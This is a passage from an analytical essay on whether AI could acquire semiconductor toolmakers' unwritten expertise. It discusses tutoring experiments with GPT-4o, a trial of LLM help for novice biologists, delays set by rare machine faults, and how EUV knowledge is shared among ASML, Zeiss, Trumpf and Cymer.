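But the model's findings were mostly about tone. Novices given the eight steps did significantly better on caring than those given the experts' guide, but not on usefulness. They opened about 60% of their replies with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% for novices whose steps GPT-4o had written without seeing the conversations. The experts' guide also included encouragement, but as one option in a long list. When GPT-4o had to fit what it found in the same conversations into three steps, its guidance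 did no better than the experts'. The layout of the experts' guide may therefore explain their poor results at least as well as any inability to put their knowledge into words.

Replies that GPT-4o wrote using tips from two college websites on correcting students in any subject scored about as high overall as those it wrote using the guidance from the conversations, though lower on usefulness. Eight experienced tutors checked a sample of the scores and agreed with GPT-4o more closely on caring than on usefulness.

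The results depended on the quality of the model. Two Anthropic models from 2025 largely reproduced the results for model-written replies, but with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' guide did better than anything the model extracted.

This kind of tutoring is done in words and had already been recorded, so GPT-4o could read both the pupil's mistake and the expert's answer. A report on a realignment may record only that the machine passed its test. The method looks more promising for troubleshooting than for realignment, because engineers already do much of their troubleshooting in words. A toolmaker could collect old cases in which a junior engineer chose the wrong remedy, ask senior engineers what they would have done, without requiring them to explain why, and use a model to look for the pattern in their answers.

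### Copying what one system has learned

When an experienced engineer retires, her successor has to learn the job from the beginning. A trained model's skill is stored in its weights, a file that the company can copy as often as it likes. The copy includes whatever the model has learned that nobody can put into words. This partly answers the objection from Johnson and colleagues that knowledge loses something when people write it down, because copying the file doesn't require anyone to do so.

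Copying also lets a company pool experience. Suppose a fault occurs on each machine once in ten years. An engineer with five machines will encounter it about once every two years, and could spend a whole career learning to handle it well. A system that serves a thousand machines will encounter it about a hundred times a year.

But a model doesn't automatically keep what it learns on a job. Its owner can retrain it on the new case, or the system can add a note to a store that all the copies read. Notes are quicker, but they hold only what the system can express, so they have the same limitation as technicians' written notes. Retraining needs data from customers' fabs, and a chipmaker may not want its service records to improve a system that its competitors also use. Some of what one copy learns, such as which gas line is weak in a particular fab, will be useless elsewhere. Copies of one model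 would also be more likely than human technicians to all misread an alarm in the same way.

Skill pooled in a model is also easier to steal. If a toolmaker had trained a model that captured its staff's unwritten knowledge, a thief who copied the company's files would get much of that knowledge too.

### Using human hands before robots are ready

An AI system that knew everything a technician knows would still need someone to do the physical work. Robots may do it eventually, but some writers who expect AI to bring very rapid industrial growth, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, think AI systems could direct people in the meantime. A worker would wear a camera and a headset, and the AI system would see what the worker sees, say what to do next, and correct mistakes as they happened. People with little training could then do work that now takes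 an experienced technician. Many people would be available for this work because AI would have taken over many other jobs.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the same pool of workers to answer the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. Binder also argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could operate robots, noting that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The argument is about a future system that can do all the cognitive work people do, and Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to this.

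The arithmetic works only if people who have lost other jobs can do whatever the machines can't, which is doubtful for toolmaking. A former accountant guided by an AI system through a headset wouldn't know by feel how far to turn an adjusting screw, and the AI system can't feel the screw through a camera. A screwdriver that measured torque would help with some tasks, though probably not all.

A randomized trial in a biology laboratory gives some idea of how far AI advice can make up for a lack of training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. 77 participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 had only the internet. All of them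 received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions.

The models did not significantly increase the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI help did so (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). With so few finishers in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and other results showed signs of one. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical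 task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model. This fits the experience of the laser builders, who learned where to put the capacitor by seeing one in place. During the study, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

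Davidson and Hadshar envisage a better arrangement than the one in this study. The participants typed questions, and 60% of them uploaded images, but no system watched them work and interrupted when they went wrong. They also had to plan everything themselves, whereas a toolmaker would give a new technician a procedure and the right parts. Clumsiness was one problem, but the models also often recommended the wrong materials in one task.

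Defenders of the view can also reply that the models in the trial are well over a year old and later ones are much stronger. By August 2026, according to Binder, AI systems were proving long-open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Stronger models should recommend the wrong materials less often, so some of the failures in the trial would probably not happen today. But the models of 2025 already beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting and still did little to help novices finish the work, so higher test scores can't show how much a current model would help. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with current models, preferably with head-mounted cameras on the workers and, to make the results useful to toolmakers, tasks that involve a vacuum chamber.

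## The view that machine time and experiments set the pace

When a toolmaker ships the first machine of a new design, nobody knows everything that will go wrong with it. A seal may start to leak in its second year, or one customer's wafers may reflect light in a way that confuses a sensor. Nobody has this knowledge yet, even tacitly. People will get it by running the machine, seeing it fail and working out why, and even a perfect learner would have to wait for the failures.

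Someone who thinks this wait sets the pace can still believe that AI would quickly learn whatever the staff already know. The AI Futures Project, for instance, is known for forecasting very fast AI progress, yet its *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) predicts that much lithography research "will still be bottlenecked by physical experimentation with processes and materials".

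Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy over decades, make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025). AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so gave developers better data for improving them. But that took over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote that AI now "needs to learn by doing."

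### What people find out only by using a machine

Good evidence on this comes from a neighbouring industry. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own circuit-board factories. One used a laser to inspect tiny dots of solder paste, and the other placed chips on the dots. After the machines reached the factories, users ran into 27 problems that were worth repairing and whose causes engineers later worked out. Of these, 22 surprised both users and developers.

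The chip-placing machine, for example, used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked in the laboratory, where the sample boards were green, but sometimes failed in the factory, where some boards were light yellow. The factory staff knew that the colour varied but did not know that the developers would care. The developers had also tested the machine with adhesive tape instead of solder paste, to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials, so they did not discover that chips would slide off the mounds of paste.

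In 15 of the 22 cases, the relevant information existed while the designers were working on the machine, and in ten of those they already had it. An AI system that asked enough questions, or simulated the factory well enough, might have prevented many of these surprises without any machine time. But it would have needed to ask a lot of questions, because a circuit board has many properties, and its colour became important only when the designers chose a particular camera and lighting.

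The other seven problems arose from things people did after the machines were installed. In one case, engineers working on another part of the process made the boards' plastic coating slightly thinner. The inspection machine's laser then passed through the coating and reflected off metal inside the board, which made its measurements unreliable. Nobody could have warned the designers about this, because the decision to thin the coating had not yet been made.

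The study probably undercounts faults that take years to appear. The older of the two designs had been in use for only two years when the researchers began collecting data, so they could not have seen the failure of a part that wears out after five. In *Inside the black box*, Rosenberg (1982) gives metal fatigue in aeroplanes as an example of a problem that appears only after extensive use. He also quotes the economist Burton Klein, who thought radar developers had probably spent much more on reliability than on all their other problems combined. Knowledge gained from use can be very valuable. Von Hippel and Tyre cite Rosenberg's figure that, after a decade of use, maintaining a jet engine may cost only 30% of what it did at first.

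In the 1990s, when toolmakers were moving to light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, lithography lenses had a fault that developed slowly. Laser Focus World's *materials challenge 193 nm optics* reports that researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory shone a laser through a lens made of fused silica, a very pure glass, and found a ring of stress around the area the beam had covered. The light had made the glass denser, an effect called compaction, and this distorted the lens. The discovery mattered because scanner lenses had to last about ten years. People learned about compaction by exposing a lens to the light and then inspecting it, so a master optician could not have taught an apprentice about it beforehand.

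### How long a learner has to wait

Take again a fault that strikes each machine once in ten years on average, and suppose that a learner needs ten examples to understand it. In a fleet of 20 machines the fault appears twice a year, so ten examples take five years. In a fleet of 500 it appears 50 times a year, and ten examples take about ten weeks. In general:

time = examples needed ÷ (fault rate × fleet size)

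The fault rate here is the number of faults per machine per year, so the time for the larger fleet is 10 ÷ (0.1 × 500), or 0.2 years. These times are averages, and because faults arrive irregularly, the owner of the small fleet could easily wait 3.5 or 6.5 years instead of 5.

A toolmaker with few machines in the field therefore learns slowly about rare faults, however good its software is. It can learn about many different faults over the same five years, but some faults hide others. If a pump fails every month, nobody finds out what would have broken in the sixth month until engineers stop those failures. AI Futures Project lists as an open question whether Chinese lithography developers must solve their problems one after another or can work on them in parallel.

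Checking that a repair has worked also takes machine time. The same statistics apply to self-driving cars, which Kalra and Paddock examined in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives one of their results. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

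The distance is about three times the average distance between deaths at that rate, and the same multiple applies to machines. To show that a redesigned seal fails no more than once in ten years, a toolmaker needs about 30 machine-years without a failure. The fleet of 20 would take 18 months to accumulate that much running time, and the fleet of 500 would take about three weeks.

### What AI could shorten

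Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people who identify a bottleneck often end the conversation there. They note that clinical trials, for example, may hold up new medicines even if AI speeds up drug discovery, and say the next question is whether testing can be made faster. The AI Futures Project suggests three ways to reduce the delay in lithography: better simulations could replace some experiments, automated laboratories could run more of them, and AI researchers could learn more from each one.

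Each of these would change a number in the formula. The table uses invented figures to show how much such changes could affect the fleet of 20.

| Change | Calculation | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 ÷ (0.1 × 20) | 5 years |
| The learner needs only three examples | 3 ÷ (0.1 × 20) | 18 months |
| Rougher treatment makes the fault five times as common | 10 ÷ (0.5 × 20) | 1 year |
| The owner pools data with the owners of 480 similar machines | 10 ÷ (0.1 × 500) | 10 weeks |
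| All of these together | 3 ÷ (0.5 × 500) | 4 days |

The last row is unrealistic, because no fab would let a toolmaker mistreat its production machines. But it shows that the savings multiply, so several modest improvements could combine into a large one.

A learner needs fewer examples if it starts with better knowledge. Potter (2026), in *Technology as a Search Problem*, describes invention as a search through a vast number of possible designs, in which each bit of information halves what is left. The same reasoning applies to finding a fault. If there are about 1,000 possible causes and each experiment rules out half of those remaining, ten experiments will find the right one. A system that had read every service report and could first narrow the list to 16 causes would need only four. The saving would be much larger if each experiment could test only one cause. Toolmakers can measure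 the value of prior knowledge, and Lam Research has done so for process recipes, in an experiment where every trial cost money.

Sensors, such as a microphone on a pump, can make each failure more informative and may also record near misses. If a seal leaks slightly five times for every time it fails completely, a system that detects the slight leaks gets six examples instead of one.

Engineers can also cause faults on purpose, which worked well for lens glass. In *Compaction of fused silica under low-fluence/long-term 193-nm irradiation*, Smith, Borrelli and colleagues (1997) found that compaction depended on the number of laser pulses multiplied by the square of their intensity, so a pulse ten times as intense compacts the glass as much as 100 ordinary pulses. In *193-nm lithographic system lifetime as limited by UV compaction*, Oldham and Schenker (1997) estimated that a production lens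 would have to withstand over 2 million pulses an hour, or about 20 billion a year. On these figures, 200 million pulses at ten times the intensity would compact the glass as much as a year of use, and would take about four days at 2 million an hour.

But Smith and colleagues could trust the rule at low intensities only because they had also run long tests with weak pulses. Intense light was a less reliable shortcut for testing lens coatings because it creates ozone, which may damage a coating that would have survived normal use. Mordechai Rothschild of Lincoln Laboratory therefore wanted tests with more pulses at lower intensity. Speeding up a fault is safest when somebody already understands its cause, and an AI system facing a new kind of fault would lack that understanding.

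Pooling data depends more on whether chipmakers will share their service records than on the AI system. Organisations are reluctant to share sensitive data, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to limit how much AI can learn from many of them at once.

### What would still take time

The formula assumes that a fault is as likely in a new machine as in an old one, which is wrong for anything that wears out. If a seal lasts eight years, a toolmaker that ships 500 new machines will see no seal failures for eight years and then hundreds. Shipping more machines would not bring the first failure forward, and it would leave the toolmaker with more machines to repair. William Hughes, whom Rosenberg quotes, noticed this in the electricity industry, where companies were building ever larger generating units. He wrote that the necessary experience "cannot be acquired by increasing the number of similar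 new units". He thought the industry should build perhaps two to six pioneering units in the first few years of a major advance, since the worst problems might not appear until the units had run for some years.

AI could not remove this wait by thinking harder. A stress test might shorten it, but somebody would first have to suspect the seal.

Customers also keep changing what they do with the machines. Von Hippel and Tyre conclude that "one can never get it right" because users go on learning and then want something different. A simulation of a fab can't include a resist that the fab will adopt next year. Bell Laboratories could sort out the programming of its computer-controlled telephone exchanges only by letting them handle real calls. According to the AI Futures Project, lithography machines likewise have to process real wafers in capable fabs, with engineers from the toolmaker and the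 chipmaker working closely together.

The learner's location also matters. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that different workplaces contain different clues about what is wrong with a new machine. An AI system at a toolmaker's headquarters would get only the clues that somebody sent it.

However, much of the waiting may be short. In the circuit-board factories, most of the mismatches that existed when a machine arrived were discovered within a month. The view is therefore strongest for slow or rare faults and for changes that customers have yet to make, and weaker for the many ordinary problems that appear as soon as the machine is switched on.

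### Where the three views part

The views differ on five questions.

| Question | Knowledge passes only between people | AI could learn most of it quickly | Machine time sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much is unrecorded? | Most of what matters, and people keep adding to it | A lot, mainly because nobody has written it down | A lot, including things that nobody knows yet |
| Can it move without people? | Rarely | Yes, in documents, recordings and copies of a model | Yes, once somebody has discovered it |
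| Do data capture it? | Only the part that the group has put into words | Mostly, if sensors record what experts react to | Only after the event has happened |
| Can machines do the handwork? | Doubtful, because people learn the feel of a job beside others | Eventually, and until then AI can direct people | Perhaps, but robots also need practice on real parts |
| How many trials does a learner need? | Very many, unless it has a teacher | Few, because it starts with so much knowledge | Enough for the waiting to take up most of the time |

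A person could reasonably judge this view differently for different jobs, such as learning that an optical mount creeps, turning its adjusting screw, or discovering compaction in lens glass.

The number of trials may be the hardest of the five to settle. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, points out that software can return detailed error messages in milliseconds, while physical experiments are far slower. So it matters a great deal whether a very capable AI system would get a new technology right the first time or only after much trial and error. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long capable AI workers would take to develop a specific technology, and gives only one public example, Binder's work on solar power. An estimate for a scanner would require a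 list of its faults, how often each occurs and how many machines are running. Toolmakers presumably have much of this information for their existing machines, but for a new design they too would have to wait for it.

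## How EUV knowledge is divided among ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners, but it describes itself as an architect and integrator and says suppliers account for about 85% of the bill of materials, the full list of a machine's parts (ASML, 2023). The specialised EUV knowledge lies mainly with four companies. ASML designs and assembles the machine. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, a German maker of lasers and machine tools, makes the laser that drives the light source. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source.

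EUV is a useful test of how much toolmaking knowledge people can write down, because the knowledge is divided among separate companies. Engineers at Zeiss don't work alongside engineers at Trumpf, so the companies have to put what they need from each other into specifications or send people.

### From a tin droplet to a printed wafer

The lasers in these machines cannot emit EUV light, so the machine makes it by heating tin. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017), a paper by engineers from Cymer and ASML, describes the steps. A droplet generator forces molten tin through a nozzle into a vacuum vessel. The jet breaks into tiny drops, and about 100 of these merge to form each final droplet, which is 20 to 30 micrometres across. Each second, 50,000 droplets fly through the vessel, about 1.5 millimetres apart.

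A carbon dioxide laser, usually on the floor below, hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse spreads the tin into a wider, thinner target, and a much stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light in all directions. A large curved mirror called the collector gathers part of this light and sends it through a small opening into the scanner. More mirrors direct it onto the reticle and then project a reduced image of the reticle's pattern onto the wafer. Platforms called stages carry the reticle and the wafer past the light in step.

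Each mirror reflects at most about 67% of the EUV light, so only about 2% remains after ten reflections (0.67^10). To expose 100 wafers an hour, a scanner needs only about half a watt of EUV light at the wafer, but delivering that requires about 200 watts from the source and more than 20,000 watts from the laser.

The companies' own accounts suggest roughly this division of the work:

| Part of the machine | Mainly responsible | Others who contributed |
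| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive laser | Trumpf | ASML, which designed the complete laser units until about 2021 |
| Droplet generator and source vessel | ASML's San Diego site, formerly Cymer's | Trumpf, through the timing and shape of the laser pulses |
| Collector mirror | ASML's San Diego site | Fraunhofer IOF, a German research institute that developed coatings for Cymer |
| Mirrors inside the scanner | Zeiss | Fraunhofer researchers, on coatings |
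| Reticle handling, clamps and sensors | ASML | TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Philips |
| Stages, software and the complete machine | ASML | Chipmakers, which ran the early machines |

### Skills that took years to build

Cymer's search for a company that could build the laser it needed led it to Trumpf. Peter Leibinger, then Trumpf's vice chairman, recalls in Laser Focus World's *Market Insights* that he gave the project a 5% chance of commercial success. Two or three years later, at least 15 to 20 researchers were working on it and still had no idea how realistic it was.

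Trumpf had to learn to shape the laser pulse. Some of the light in a pulse normally runs ahead and some lags behind, which wastes energy when the target is a tiny droplet in flight. A team under the physicist Michael Kösters built a module that packs the light more tightly. Burgbacher writes in *EUV technology* that the module doubled the yield of EUV light, and that without it the scanners would have remained well below 125 wafers an hour, the rate chipmakers needed for the machines to be profitable. Fomenkov and colleagues credit what appears to be the same module to the Cymer and ASML team. Both accounts may be fair, since the best pulse depends on the droplet it has to hit.

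A formula in ASML slides published by EUV Litho shows how closely the companies' skills depend on one another:

EUV power = laser power × conversion efficiency × transmission × (1 − dose overhead)

Conversion efficiency is the share of laser energy that becomes usable EUV light, transmission is the share of that light that gets out of the source, and dose overhead is the power that engineers hold back to keep every exposure equally bright. Fomenkov and colleagues give figures for the first sources shipped to customers and for a 2013 development version. Between the two, laser power on the droplets rose from about 8 to 12 kilowatts, conversion efficiency rose from 0.8% to 2.5%, and dose overhead fell from about 45% to 30%. Multiplied together, these changes should have raised output about sixfold. Output rose fivefold, from 10 to 50 watts, which is close given how rounded the figures are.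 The largest gain came from conversion efficiency, which neither a laser specialist nor a droplet specialist could have improved much alone.

Cymer's specialists had to deliver each droplet to within about 2 micrometres of its target while it travelled at 60 to 120 metres a second. Raising the power made this harder, because the plasma from one droplet disturbs the next. The engineers responded by making the droplets fly faster, which spaced them further apart but required higher gas pressure behind the tin. Progress was much slower than ASML had hoped. In October 2012, sources at customers' sites were running at 11 watts and seven wafers an hour, and ASML was aiming for 105 watts and 69 wafers an hour in time for chip production in 2014 (ASML, 2012). In 2014 the machines were still at about ten wafers an hour, according to Peter Kürz of Zeiss. The team first held 210 watts for an hour in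 late 2015 or early 2016.

Keeping the collector clean took years as well. The mirror sits close to the exploding tin, and a few nanometres of contamination can ruin it. Engineers fill the vessel with thin hydrogen gas, which slows the flying tin. Some of the hydrogen splits into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that pumps remove. But stannane can break down when it touches a surface and leave tin on it. By 2017 collectors had lasted over 100 billion pulses, which at 50,000 a second is about 23 days of continuous firing. Current ones typically last well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

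In 2018 the collectors in a new 250-watt source began to degrade very fast after several hours of operation, and ASML's chief technology officer joined daily meetings about the problem. According to Brunton's account for ASML, *What have materials got to do with it?* (2022), the team suspected heat, gas flow, mechanics and the plasma before noticing that the collector did better under certain conditions. The cause was chemical, and the team changed the conditions inside the source to suit the material instead of looking for a material that could survive there.

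The delay probably came more from working out what the failures meant than from waiting for machine time. Nobody had the knowledge until the source failed, but the failure appeared within hours, so the team did not have to wait long for each example. An AI system that suggested chemistry in the first week could have shortened the delay. The source also worked before its physics was well understood. It was already working when researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got their simulations to match ASML's measurements. Their project lead told I-Connect007's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* that they could now "start to gain insight" into what makes the source perform well or poorly. In 1971, the builders of the TEA laser similarly had a working device whose physics they did not fully understand.

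Zeiss began its EUV work in the mid-1990s. Kürz took over the programme in 1999 with a team of a dozen. He says in LASER World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon* that the first prototype optics took more than six years. By 2020 Zeiss had more than 1,000 people making and measuring the mirrors, and a single mirror of the latest generation took more than a year. He says that if such a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre.

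Zeiss grinds and polishes a mirror, measures its surface, corrects it with an ion beam, and repeats the process several times (slides by Bihr, 2022). It then coats the mirror with more than 100 layers, each at most a few nanometres thick. Coating is slow to learn, even for specialists. A manager at optiX fab, another German company that coats EUV mirrors, told the equipment maker Bühler that developing the recipe for one mirror can take up to two years.

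Zeiss uses robots for the polishing, and the ion beam follows a measured map of the remaining errors, so these long times are not good evidence of a craft that nobody can write down. Kürz says the huge challenge is measurement rather than polishing. Zeiss measures the newest mirrors inside vacuum chambers five metres across, because moving air and sound would spoil the result. A rival without such instruments could not tell a good mirror from a bad one, however skilled its polishers were. Much of this knowledge is therefore in equipment and records, which helps an AI system that has access to them. The system would still have to wait while each mirror is repeatedly polished and measured.

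ASML's own speciality is combining the parts into a working machine. In 2012 it reported that its then-new EUV model could line up a chip's layers to within 1.3 nanometres. This precision depends on the stages, sensors, mirrors and software together, so it is hard to say which engineer's knowledge produced it. The companies can rehearse parts of the assembly. Bihr's slides show mirror modules at Zeiss with aluminium dummies in place of the mirrors, presumably so that engineers can fit and test the frames before risking the real mirrors.

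Experience with one generation of scanners does not make the next one quick to develop. ASML's latest scanners, called High NA, collect light over a wider range of angles to print finer patterns. ASML says in its 2025 annual report that it took almost ten years of work to bring the first EXE:5200B, a High NA model, to full specification at a customer's site. By the end of 2025, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA machines.

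### How knowledge crosses company borders

People often carry this knowledge from one company to another. Trumpf sent Kösters to the Netherlands for four months to coordinate with ASML. ASML's *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* describes staff who spend time with suppliers and "transfer teams" that bring in new suppliers. This close contact can produce results quickly. According to an ASML interview in Trumpf's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, the two companies took nine months to turn a prototype into an industrial module that isolates the start of the laser from its amplifiers. Trumpf then shipped the module from Germany to ASML's laboratory in San Diego.

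ASML went further with Cymer and bought the company, in a deal worth €1.95 billion when it was announced. The two had already worked together closely for more than a year. ASML said the purchase would make their cooperation more efficient by "knitting development teams closer together" and by simplifying management and supply. This reasoning fits the view that toolmaking knowledge passes only between people who work together, and the power of the light source rose a great deal afterwards. But Cymer also gained a richer owner, so it's unclear how much the closer contact mattered.

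ASML bought only a minority stake in Zeiss's optics subsidiary, Carl Zeiss SMT. In 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of the company and to help pay for research on the next generation of optics. Zeiss kept control and went on making the mirrors itself. The arrangement worked, which suggests that knowledge can move between separate companies.

ASML also got money from its customers Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which all bought stakes in the company in 2012, according to the encyclopedia entry *ASML Holding*. Their experience probably contributed more to the machines' development. ASML placed five first-generation EUV machines with customers, who could then start developing their processes five to seven years before machines fit for mass production arrived. Chipmakers therefore have some knowledge of EUV that ASML learns only if they share it.

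TNO brought in knowledge from outside the chip industry. To place the reticle, it adapted a sensor that satellites use to find their position from the pattern of the stars, according to TNO's *A partnership built on the dream of EUV success* (2023). With Philips and Berliner Glas, it designed a clamp that holds wafers and reticles by electrostatic force, because the usual suction does not work in a vacuum. TNO's research on how gas and liquid flow together in oil and gas pipelines helped ASML keep the water in place in its immersion scanners. People also move between TNO and ASML. Antoine Kempen, whom ASML credits with an essential part in solving the 2018 collector problem, had spent seven years at TNO.

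ASML's handover of the drive laser's design to Trumpf is the best-documented transfer of design knowledge. Until about 2021, ASML designed the complete laser units in consultation with Trumpf's specialists, and Trumpf built the modules to extremely detailed specifications. ASML then decided to hand over the whole design. LINK's *Cultuuromslag bij Trumpf met hulp van ASML en TNO werpt vruchten af* (2025), an article in a Dutch trade magazine, describes what followed. Trumpf first drew up a new organisation chart and expected the other changes to follow, but they did not. Three of its architects then worked with three from ASML on a new generation of the laser. They trained twenty colleagues over a year, and about a hundred more people took part in a later programme.

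So moving the responsibility took years of contact between people who already knew a great deal about the same laser, which suggests that sending the files would not have been enough. Yet most of the problems the article describes were about who could decide what and how managers behaved, and far fewer were about laser physics. An AI system that had learned the contents of every design document would have helped little with managers who felt passed over.

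Repair knowledge has moved more easily. Trumpf trains ASML's staff, partly through e-learning, to do more than 95% of service work on the lasers without help. Schilling reports in *The reliability of our products is key* that Trumpf's specialists offer telephone support within 30 minutes and handle the remaining 5% of repairs. These are Trumpf's own figures and they count service actions, and the last 5% may well involve most of the difficult knowledge. Still, they show that people outside Trumpf can learn the great majority of the work through organised training.

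ASML has also tried to spread knowledge that normally stays in one technician's head or notes. It set up the Knowledge Sharing Centre, which focuses on manufacturing because engineers sometimes design parts that nobody can make, when someone elsewhere could have warned them. The centre arranges meetings, joint projects and events, and gets suppliers to explain their techniques to designers. Mikrocentrum's *Knowledge Sharing Centre ensures the transfer of essential knowledge* (2022) describes how ASML opened the centre to other companies, including the instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific. Arno Sprengers, who had led the centre for eight years, said ASML had to be careful not to let the gap between itself and its suppliers become too big.

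The centre was still active in 2024, when Mikroniek (2024), a Dutch precision engineering magazine, listed it as the organiser of a conference on manufacturability. Related meetings deal with cleanliness, and Bits&Chips mentions one that 175 people attended. Sprengers thinks people are already "drowning in knowledge" and need someone to direct them to the right piece. AI might be well suited to that task. But the organisers ask companies to share only generic knowledge and let them keep their secrets, so the centre is unlikely to spread the finer details of droplet timing. Attendance figures also don't show whether suppliers went on to make better parts.

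### What a specification records

Wherever two companies' parts meet, somebody has to write down requirements for each part that colleagues in one building might only have discussed. For the light source, Fomenkov and colleagues list requirements for power, wavelength range, beam size and spread, dose stability and lifetime. The light must fall within a band 2% wide around 13.5 nanometres, and the source should add only a fraction of a percent to the dose error.

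For the High NA scanner, Zeiss found a way to use three mirrors instead of four in the illuminator, the part that directs light onto the reticle, so that less light would be lost. The beam then had to enter the scanner almost horizontally, so ASML had to rotate the source by about 28 degrees. ASML's engineers needed to know the new angle, but not how Zeiss makes its mirrors.

This is good evidence that company boundaries force people to record requirements, but much weaker evidence that they force people to record methods. ASML's 105-watt target was public in 2012, and the world's leading specialists still took years to reach it. A good specification may even reduce the need to explain methods to outsiders. For the new laser, ASML stated what the laser had to do in the machine and only sketched how Trumpf should achieve it, whereas the old specifications were extremely detailed.

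Trumpf seems to have formalised its work more because of growth than because of the border. Its EUV unit expanded from 200 to 1,500 people in about a decade. In the early days, its principal architect says, people solved many problems through informal conversation because everyone knew whom to ask. Later nobody was sure who was deciding what, and the company had to define roles and responsibilities. This does not show that anyone also wrote down what people had told each other about lasers in those conversations.

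Specifications also leave out problems that nobody anticipated. The collector trouble of 2018 came from the combined effect of tin, hydrogen and the mirror's materials under new conditions. The machine would still have failed even if each part had met its own requirements. A large part of the integrators' job at ASML is therefore to understand how the parts affect one another.

### Whether the division hinders copying

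No single person could know all of this, and no single archive holds it. Trumpf's laser has about 450,000 parts, and Kürz says thousands of developers have worked on EUV. Trumpf's principal architect says ASML saw no sense in keeping a large team just to connect Trumpf's modules and take responsibility for the result. ASML gave up designing the laser, so someone who stole all of ASML's files would presumably lack much of the newest laser's design, as well as Zeiss's polishing records.

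Dividing EUV knowledge among several companies makes it harder to copy, mainly because a copier has to replace them all at once, whether or not they have written their knowledge down. In *Meeting Moore's Law*, de Man, van Weele and colleagues (2013) studied four projects in ASML's supplier network and found that ASML could innovate with many partners because each project combined the knowledge of only a few. They also found that this works only when the partners are highly skilled. A newcomer could easily copy the arrangement and still lack the skilled partners it needs.

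The division helps a rival in one way, by giving it more places to hire from. Some of the necessary knowledge came from work on satellites and oil pipelines, and TNO now supports several other chip and equipment manufacturers around the world.

For an AI system, permission to read the companies' archives matters more than the number of archives. A system that had read the records of all four companies could find connections that no engineer has the access to see, such as a pattern in Zeiss's coating data that predicts trouble in a customer's scanner. In 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French company Mistral AI, partly to explore the use of AI in its own research and operations. ASML can give such a system access to its own files, including Cymer's in San Diego, but Zeiss and Trumpf would have to agree to share theirs.

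## How long toolmakers' engineers and technicians take to become competent

The months that toolmakers allow new engineers for practice and supervised work are a rough measure of how much a machine's manuals leave out. If the manuals contained everything needed to service the machine, an engineer could start work as soon as she had read them.

A new field service engineer usually takes courses, then works beside experienced colleagues at a customer's fab, and later handles jobs alone. Toolmakers mostly mention how long this takes in announcements and recruitment material, so few of the figures are measurements. ASML (2020) gave an estimate for EUV engineers when it opened a training centre in Taiwan, and *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix* gives another for simpler work. *The optimization of ASML's Training Center regarding efficiency and effectiveness* (Muijters, 2023), a master's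 thesis written at the company, describes the courses planned for High NA scanners. Training magazine's *Eye on Innovation* and *Path to Productivity* profile Applied Materials, an American toolmaker whose products include etch and deposition tools. Lam Research and KLA, which makes inspection machines, also tell recruits roughly what to expect.

| Company and job | What the time covers | Time | Basis |
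| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASML, High NA service engineers | All courses | 9 weeks | Planned curriculum, from Muijters |
| ASML, simple maintenance | Training | 3 to 6 months | Company estimate, from *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix* |
| KLA, service engineers | Online courses before hands-on training | Several months | Description by KLA |
| ASML, EUV service engineers in Taiwan | On-the-job training | 1 year | Job advertisement by ASML |
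| Lam Research, service engineers for Arizona | Hands-on training with mentors in Taiwan | 1 year | Job advertisement by Lam Research |
| Applied Materials, graduate process engineers | Courses, hands-on teaching and projects | 6 to 8 months | Programme length, from Training magazine |
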